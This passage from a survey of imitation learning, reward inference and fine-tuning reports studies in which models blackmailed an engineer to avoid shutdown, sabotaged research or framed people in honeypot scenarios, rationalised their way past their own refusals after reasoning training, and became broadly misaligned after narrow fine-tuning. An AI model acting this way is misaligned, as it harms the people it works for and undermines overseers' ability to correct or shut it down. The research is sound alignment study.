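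Richer data might expose such errors, since people who study for an exam do it differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans agree that this may help, but caution that models that describe the underlying mechanism better don't always predict better. For example, grammar-based language models predicted the next word less well than simpler models that ignored grammar.

### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

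A learner could instead infer the operator's goal and way of planning together, choosing the simplest combination that fits the operator's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails even if the learner knows what the operator would do in every situation. In their terms, a *planner* p is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, and the pair explains the operator's policy π if p(R) = π.

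Any reward can explain any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. A preference for simplicity doesn't solve this, for the following reasons:

1. Any pair that explains π contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn π into a pair that explains it trivially. In one such pair, the operator wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the operator wants to make exactly the turns they make. In a third, they want to avoid those turns and always choose the worst option.
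3. These trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. The true pair also has to specify where the operator's behavior departs from their goals, and by how much. It is therefore probably more complex than the trivial ones.

Reversing both the true planner and the true reward gives another explanation, about as simple as the true one. Under this explanation, the operator in the courtyard example wants slow deliveries and is bad at arranging them.

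Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short, and argue informally for the fourth. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include many such details. Unlike the ambiguity that remains with a correct demonstrator model, this one doesn't necessarily go away when the learner sees more environments.

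They respond by adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Assuming that the operator usually does better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed explanation.

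Another response is to use evidence other than behavior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and call because her cards are strong, or she may want Bob to win and call because he is confident that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, so only her reasoning distinguishes them. To use this evidence, an observer would need to know what each step of her reasoning refers to, which is hard to establish for a human brain. A developer could more easily ask the operator about the courtyard, but would then have to assume that the answer was accurate.

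### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's planner. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small grid worlds, including some that underestimated risks and some that gave in to nearby temptations. They gave each learning method 8,000 demonstrations.

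One method knew the true rewards for 7,000 of these, used them to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another knew no rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. All figures are percentages:

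| Method | Reward, all 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Reward, Boltzmann demonstrator | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Learn planner, starting near optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
| Learn planner, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
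| Exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but only when some rewards were known or the demonstrator was initially assumed to be competent. Without either condition, the network predicted actions best but earned almost no reward. As in the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, the planner and the reward together fit the behavior, but the reward was useless by itself. Predicting behavior correctly in a changed environment therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the right goal.

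The last row replaces the network with an exact planning calculation that suits an optimal demonstrator. This version earned the most when the demonstrator was optimal and very little when the demonstrator was noisy. It predicted actions poorly, but high accuracy is difficult here because many states had several equally good actions. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecise planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, and that better planning networks could change this. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed, so the study doesn't show how many are needed to learn a planner instead of assuming one.

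### Which errors are harmless?

In 2022, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the demonstrator model a learner with unlimited data can tolerate. Their first criterion is that the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true one in the training environment. By this criterion, a learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator can tolerate no errors. If it assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator instead, it can tolerate anyone who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. This excludes the operator with the courtyard habit, who usually takes the worse route.

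An error that does no harm in one building can lead the robot to choose badly in another. If the operator took the courtyard route on only 40 percent of trips, the learner would correctly conclude that the direct route is better in this building. But it would still infer a courtyard bonus of about 2.6, and in a building where the courtyard added only 20 meters, the robot would make the detour.

For both noisily rational models, if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, the only harmless error is a temperature that is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

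The learner also has to assume a discount factor and know the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that an error in either, no matter how small, can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. This corresponds to a distance of about 0.5 on a scale that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a small error would lead to a reward with similar best policies.

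The earlier lobby example of potential shaping shows how this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 9,000 for entering and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving one step later still cancel, just as 9 and 10 did. If the operator's discount factor is really 0.91, the discounted penalty is 9,100, so each visit to the lobby reduces the total reward by 100. That could outweigh everything the operator cares about. A learner biased toward small rewards would avoid such extreme numbers, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward remains among them.

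They also proved that if behavior varies continuously with the reward, a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, an operator who prefers the dock to the exit by 0.001 and one with the opposite preference both choose almost at random. An error that is large by this measure may do little harm, because the measure ignores scale. It treats these two operators as opposites, although neither would lose much if the robot got their preference wrong.

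### When better models lead to better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that reward inference can go badly wrong in the worst case, but argued that this case is unlikely in practice. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they could construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This demonstrator departs from the assumed behavior only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, like an operator who steers at exactly 31.7 degrees far more often than at any nearby angle.

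Under a smoothness condition, they proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real and assumed behavior in the states they visit, and c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. The bound therefore tightens as the demonstrator model improves. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This can fail even in a simple nine-cell grid, where Hong and colleagues found that moving up was best when the unknown reward was below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

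In experiments with simulated biases, small errors in the demonstrator model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the recorded play, then gradually moved the assumed demonstrator model from near-optimal play toward that policy. As they did, the estimate of where the players wanted to land became steadily more accurate.

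Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so a rival explanation like the courtyard's scenery could not arise. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate criticize as unrealistic. The lobby example depends on many rewards fitting equally well, so this assumption explains much of the disagreement. Even if the error in the learned reward is small, a system may still behave badly in a new environment, since Hong and colleagues note that some dynamics amplify small differences between rewards.

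### How much should a method assume?

If the expert isn't optimal or the learner assumes the wrong temperature, the transfer guarantees of Villin and colleagues still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Like the λ term in the adaptation bound, this error comes from a mismatch that more demonstrations of the same kind don't correct.

The trade-off therefore holds for demonstrator models, but only within limits. A learner that assumes a nearly perfect operator needs the fewest trips but is the most easily misled by a habit, and the harm may appear only when the environment changes. Assuming less helps up to a point. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates errors better than one that assumes optimality, but in Shah and colleagues' study, the network that started with no assumption of competence did worst.

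An accurate assumption about how the demonstrator behaves can improve both efficiency and reliability. In *Human irrationality*, irrational behavior sometimes made rewards easier to infer when the learner knew what kind of irrationality to expect. For the delivery robot, telling the learner about the old construction work would help more than recording another thousand trips through the courtyard.

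## Do language models trained on demonstrations transfer worse than those trained on rewards?

Language models trained on demonstrations have often transferred worse than models trained on rewards, but part of the gap came from the choice of demonstrations. In some comparisons, every demonstration used the same instructions. In others, the demonstration-trained model saw one solution per problem, while the reward-trained model made eight attempts at each. When the demonstrations were more varied or more numerous, models trained on them did about as well as those trained on rewards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

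### Copying text and learning from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioral cloning applied to text, where each token of a demonstrated response is an action to copy. Sun and van der Schaar point out that pretraining also fits this description, since it clones whatever people wrote. In both cases, the model trains only on text that someone else produced, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

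Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers works from the model's own attempts. A common algorithm is GRPO, which Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) use in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
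4. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Like DAgger, this method trains the model on situations it gets into itself, with a checker in place of the expert. But the developers supply the reward, so the model doesn't have to infer a goal from demonstrations. Comparing SFT with this kind of RL therefore doesn't show how copying compares with reward inference.

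### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task based on real streets, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also tested the model on cards of a different color and routes in new cities.

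Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. The results in the new settings, in percent, were:

| Change | Before | After more RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
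| New card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

(The figures for new direction words are the share of single steps that were correct.)

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the RL-trained model still failed on 85 percent of text puzzles with new card values. Its improvement also depended on revising answers after feedback from the checker. RL raised success with new card values by only 0.48 percentage points with one check per puzzle, compared with 5.99 points with ten.

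Chu and colleagues gave both methods equal computation, which doesn't guarantee equal performance in the training setting. When the cards were images, SFT never matched RL even under the original rules, despite ten further runs with different settings. RL failed on the card game without SFT beforehand, because the model gave rambling responses that the checker could not score. RL also could not restore transfer to a model that had already had too much SFT.

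### Instructions that never change

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is surprisingly large for a change of vocabulary. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model still knew how to solve the task but had learned to ignore the instructions. If every training prompt gives the same instructions, the rules "follow the instructions" and "use the usual words" fit the data equally well, just as "dock" and "exit" did for the delivery robot.

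The test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer with words such as "up," then told to answer with numbers. Its success rate was 0 percent. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt still asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. Success rose to 93 percent, because the model was solving the puzzles but still answering with the old words.

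The remedy was to replace the four direction words with random words in each training example and explain them in the prompt. Lin and colleagues also tried demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. The success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes | "Fake" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
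| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the instructions required no new puzzles, so this is another case in which the training data needed more variety rather than a larger number of similar examples. But the variety helped only with changes to the instructions, and harder puzzles required demonstrations that included reasoning.

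The same was true of the card values Chu and colleagues used in their test. Varied instructions alone raised Qwen's success rate only from 6 to 7 percent, probably because the new values were also larger than any face-card value in training. Adding reasoning raised it to 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for RL.

These results don't show that SFT makes RL unnecessary, because the reasoning demonstrations came from a model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They also chose each method's best checkpoint partly by its scores on the changed tasks, which favors methods whose transfer peaks early and then collapses, as it did for SFT on answers. RL still did better in one test, a five-card version of the card game with a Llama model (37 percent against 23).

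### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some studies may have stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long reasoning written by a larger model and checked for correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model's performance in mathematics had improved a lot, but its other abilities had improved little or got worse. Over eight passes, performance outside mathematics typically fell, then rose above its starting level.

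The content of the solutions mattered too. The table shows scores in percent after eight passes over about 20,000 examples of each kind:

| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
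| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A simple number game, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Human-written solutions, which were mostly short and sometimes left out steps, made the model worse at everything in the table. The number game required no advanced mathematics, but its demonstrations included trying an approach, checking it and backing up, which seems to have helped on other tasks. The benefit depended on the model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters instead of 14 billion gained little or got worse when Ren and colleagues trained it on the long mathematical reasoning, and its responses stayed long-winded.

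In one of their experiments, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to better transfer than one pass over 20,000, with the number of training steps and the batch size fixed. The scores were 59.9 against 46.8 percent in science and 51.7 against 45.4 percent in coding. Using fewer examples did not harm transfer here, because the model could learn each one properly.

They also compared SFT with GRPO using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, including three outside mathematics. This doesn't show that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO's results are sensitive to its setup.

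### Eight attempts instead of one

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether the usual comparison gives SFT and RL equal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions about science, planning, language and other subjects. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

For SFT, they first used one correct solution per problem, where they could obtain one. The solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the model they had trained with RL. SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions matched RL in mathematics, where both averaged about 51, but reached only 38.7 on the other subjects.

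RL had worked with eight attempts per problem, though, and SFT with only one. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT data in stages. Matching the number of correct attempts that RL had seen, 39,623, brought SFT close to RL. Matching all 138,264 attempts, including the wrong ones, closed the gap:

| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
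| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture contained 70 percent of the RL-trained model's solutions in the smaller dataset and 90 percent in the larger one. Its final score was slightly higher than RL's 43.8, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the two are nearly tied. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting model instead, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

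Copying wrong answers may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were correct. In a sample of these answers, one language model rated the steps entirely or mostly correct in 91 percent of cases, and another did so in 82 percent. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones made almost no difference (43.4 against 43.7).

A set of about 10,000 solutions, limited to problems the model had solved during RL, led to better transfer than the original set of about 15,000. GRPO makes a similar selection automatically, since it learns nothing from problems where every attempt fails. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL. Hou and colleagues say it attributes part of RL's advantage to an implicit preference for problems of medium difficulty.

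### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that more attempts at the same problems help in other subjects because the attempts show the model more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as proof by contradiction or looking for symmetry, and found 138 in all. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. The RL-trained model's solutions covered 101 methods with one attempt per problem and 132 with eight, while the attempts made during RL covered 137.

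Some of this increase is automatic, because a method is more likely to appear 100 times in a dataset eight times as large. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers trained a model without solutions that used rare methods, it used those methods less often in a test of other subjects (455 times instead of 550) and reached far fewer correct answers with them (40 instead of 108).

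They also analyzed a very simple language model mathematically. Each training problem can be solved by any of K methods and contains a cue for each one. SFT strengthens a method in proportion to how often it appears in the demonstrations. RL strengthens all of them equally, because every correct answer earns the same reward. Each test problem contains the cue for only one method. For large K, the RL-trained model nearly always solves these problems. The SFT-trained model does too if that method made up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, but it is right at most half the time if the method's share was 1/K or less. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22 percent and 1 percent.

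The theorem assumes that RL training uses the exact expected reward. This makes the task easier than it is in practice, where a model has to try a rare method before it can be rewarded for it.

### How much of the gap was real?

Hou and colleagues' results are good evidence that part of the usual gap between SFT and RL comes from the number of examples and the methods they cover. When they kept computation the same but repeated a smaller set of solutions, transfer got worse, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that repeating 2,500 examples was better than training once on 20,000, possibly because their long solutions came from another model and were harder to learn in a single pass.

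The averages may also overstate the original gap. Two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for nearly all of the difference between RL and the best small mixture. On the other ten, RL averaged 44.7 and the mixture 44.5. Some SFT models scored about 1 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10 percent. Their answers were probably not in a format that could be scored.

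The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the difference between SFT and RL. With 138,000 attempts from Qwen3-14B, SFT still scored only 36.7. It matched RL only when most of its examples came from the RL-trained model, which requires running RL first. Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

With one solution per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics using about a ninth as many attempts, but transferred worse. The extra attempts that removed this gap came from a machine working on the same problems, so they needed no further human demonstrations. Whether this is a trade-off between sample efficiency and reliability therefore depends on whether machine attempts or human demonstrations are scarce.

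### Inferring a reward from demonstrated text

A language model can also learn a reward from demonstrations, without a checker. Sun and van der Schaar use two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to explain how this differs from SFT. SFT minimizes the version that averages over the demonstrator's responses, which penalizes the model for making any of them unlikely. Adversarial methods related to GAIL can minimize the version that averages over the model's own responses, which penalizes the model for responses the demonstrator would be unlikely to give.

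The discriminator's estimate D of the probability that a response came from the demonstrator then supplies the reward:

r = log D − log(1 − D)

If a response is four times as likely to come from the demonstrator as from the model, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0.8 and the reward is about 1.4.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that cloning generally generalizes worse than IRL, citing the quadratic bound on compounding errors. But that bound concerns mistakes in the training environment, and Foster and colleagues showed that training on log-probabilities often avoids the quadratic growth. The argument therefore doesn't establish that an inferred reward would transfer better to new kinds of prompts.

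*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT on tokens is equivalent to a form of IRL, so the two approaches are not always distinct. It then extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model and uses these rewards for further training. As in the earlier equivalence results, a reward that can take any value for any token adds no new assumption about what the demonstrator wants.

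*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) learns a restricted reward from demonstrations, using only a small set of features of the whole response. Training on this reward improved both a base model and a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Whether such a reward transfers would depend on the features. If they measured only length and politeness, for example, the reward could not represent honesty.

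A direct test would train one model by SFT and another on a reward inferred from the same demonstrations, then compare them on new kinds of prompts once both do equally well on familiar ones. Such tests still seem rare for language models.

### When no program can check the answer

In the experiments on mathematics and puzzles, the reward was correct by design. A formula that equals 24 is right whatever the color of the cards. Sun and van der Schaar note that only a limited set of tasks have verifiable answers, and that most require subjective judgment. A developer who wants a model to be considerate would have to infer the reward from human data, and that reward might be wrong in new situations. Even a correct training reward isn't always enough, since Langosco and colleagues' agent learned from one and still ran past the coin.

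Training that improves reasoning can also worsen behavior. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made their models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained models often justified complying, for example by deciding that the request was "for educational purposes." Such rationalizations appeared in 6.3 percent of responses before training and 67.3 percent afterward, compared with 31.0 percent after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations taught the models to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals.

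## Can a language model learn values from few examples that hold in new situations?

A language model can, to some extent, learn values from a few examples and apply them in new situations. Small training sets have changed how models behave in situations very unlike the examples, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. How far a change spreads seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the model's character than on how many there are. But language models wrote most of the successful training data, so these results don't show that a few human demonstrations are enough.

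### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took three quarters of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons, and tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

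Zhou and colleagues inferred that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Some of their evidence came from conversations with several turns, which the 1,000 fine-tuning examples did not include. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns in these conversations, but on only 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data. Thirty dialogues are very few to teach a model to converse, so it probably had most of the ability already.

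Variety mattered more than quantity, as it did for robots. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers. Stack Exchange's varied questions led to better answers than the same number of wikiHow's "how to" questions, although the sites also differ in other ways.

LIMA provides less evidence about values. Only 13 of the training examples showed the assistant declining a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but suggested a drug to a user who wanted to secretly sedate a neighbor's barking dog. The model was also tested on 20 requests of a kind absent from its training data. It gave excellent answers to 45 percent and failed on 20 percent, but these requests tested general helpfulness, with tasks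 such as writing a comedy routine.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) disputed the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style. It compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, and the task-specific examples worked much better. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to math problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, even though many were wrong. Preference tests can therefore reward style over correctness. This is a particular problem for values, because a model can learn to sound considerate more easily than it can learn to exercise considerate judgment.

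Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score, where the program can use the model without the model counting toward its length. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), one model solved 72.2 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Without adaptation, the models they tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. Reaching 78.4 percent took a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. So a little information can be enough to get most of a model's performance, but not necessarily all of it.

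This is similar to the earlier bound, in which rules with shorter descriptions need fewer examples. Pretraining shortens the descriptions of many behaviors, presumably bad ones as well as good ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so their results don't show how much information it takes to specify a set of values.

### Resisting temptation, with and without reasons

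The most direct evidence on values comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers had found that models sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They used three kinds of *honeypots*, which are scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The three temptations were to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

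The researchers first had Claude write scenarios similar to the honeypots and respond to them. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model to reproduce those responses. Every example showed the right behavior in a situation much like the test, but misbehavior fell only to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in these transcripts, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of declining the wrong option without comment. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent.

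The last dataset, "difficult advice," was much less like the test. Its users face the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant only advises them, whereas in the honeypots it has tools and must itself decide what to do.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
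| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the best honeypot dataset using about 1/28 as many tokens. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests a broader range of behavior.

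Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

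### Why might reasons help?

A transcript in which an assistant declines to sabotage a rival system fits several rules. The assistant might care about honesty, avoid anything that looks like a test, or do only its assigned task. If it explains that sabotage would deceive the people relying on it, the last two rules fit the transcript less well. The explanation narrows the set of rules that fit the examples in a way that another refusal without an explanation would not.

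*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of the same ambiguity in preference data. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the assistant asks the user to rephrase this in English. In the other, it says that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the second response and wrote that the first seemed dismissive. A learner that saw only the choice, and not the reason, might conclude that people like longer, more detailed answers.

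Kutasov and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. To make the advice dataset, they divided Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, into sections. The rest of the process was as follows:

1. Claude generates a scenario for a section of the constitution and drafts a user's request for help.
2. Claude reviews the request and improves it.
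3. Claude writes a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit it better.

Skipping the second step left misbehavior at 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method's result. Skipping the fourth step left it at 19 percent, barely better than no extra training. So giving advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the quality of the responses. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewritten responses helped because they contained better reasons or because they were better in some other way.

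### A smaller dataset that transferred better

This result counts against a general trade-off between efficiency and reliability. The advice-trained model did about as well in the honeypots as the model trained on the largest honeypot set, and it did better on the broader assessment despite using far less data. But the two datasets differed in content as well as size, so the comparison is evidence that the choice of examples matters, but doesn't show that using fewer helps. When the content stayed the same, in the training sets of honeypots with ethical reasoning, more data reduced misbehavior further.

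The saving was also in tokens, not in human demonstrations. People wrote the constitution and designed the process, while Claude wrote the scenarios and responses. The rewriting step relied on a model that could already work out what the constitution implied for, say, a copyright dispute. A developer without such a model might need people to write the responses, and the experiment doesn't show how many they would need.

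Anthropic also ran both the training and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may depend on details of the company's models and infrastructure, and that their tests cover a limited set of failures. An independent replication on another company's models would be more convincing, especially if outsiders designed the new situations.

### Applying unfamiliar principles

A model could also learn to apply whatever principles it is given, instead of learning a fixed set of values. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to do this. Each model receives a list of principles in its prompt, drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against the principles and revises it if necessary.

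The model was first trained to imitate examples of this process, with most steps written by a larger model. It was then trained with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for learning from several attempts at the same problem. Another language model acted as the judge, rewarding revisions that improved on the draft and penalizing drafts that were worse than the original model's answers. The penalty was meant to keep the model from earning rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

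The training set contained 125 principles from people's statements about how AI should behave, and each prompt came with a random selection of them. The test used 16 other principles from the same sources, as well as professional standards from finance and medicine. Bell and colleagues compared the trained models with the original models in two conditions. In one, the original model simply had the principles in its prompt, and in the other it also followed instructions to criticize and revise its answer. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer, as a range across the five models:

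| Test | Against principles in the prompt | Against prompted criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| New principles, familiar sources | 82.5–94.7% | 66.8–86.9% |
| Medicine | 63.0–90.5% | 59.9–86.3% |
| Finance | 51.5–82.4% | 57.2–80.2% |

The trained models did better everywhere, but usually by less in the two unfamiliar fields, finance and medicine. One of the finance results was too close to 50 percent to rule out a tie. All five models also seriously violated the new principles less often after training than when they only had the principles in the prompt, though in finance and medicine this improvement was clear for only two of them.

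The judge may have been slightly too favorable to the trained model. In a smaller check, a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in 85.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 91.3 percent for the judge. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those from prompted criticism and revision, but the results were similar when Bell and colleagues compared only answers of limited length. The trained models also revised their drafts more often. When both methods revised, the trained models' answers were preferred in only 55.0 and 58.6 percent of comparisons for two models, an advantage that could be due to chance.

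The 125 principles are a small amount of human input, and the models trained with them learned a skill that carried over to principles they had not seen. However, training also used thousands of prompts and a great deal of feedback from the judge. Bell and colleagues did not vary the number of principles, so the results don't show whether 20 would have worked as well. The models still need someone to state the right principles for each new situation.

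### Bad examples spread too

Narrow training can also change a model's values when nobody intends it to. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48.

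The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with a request for examples for a security course, so the wider change depended on both the code and the implied reason for writing it.

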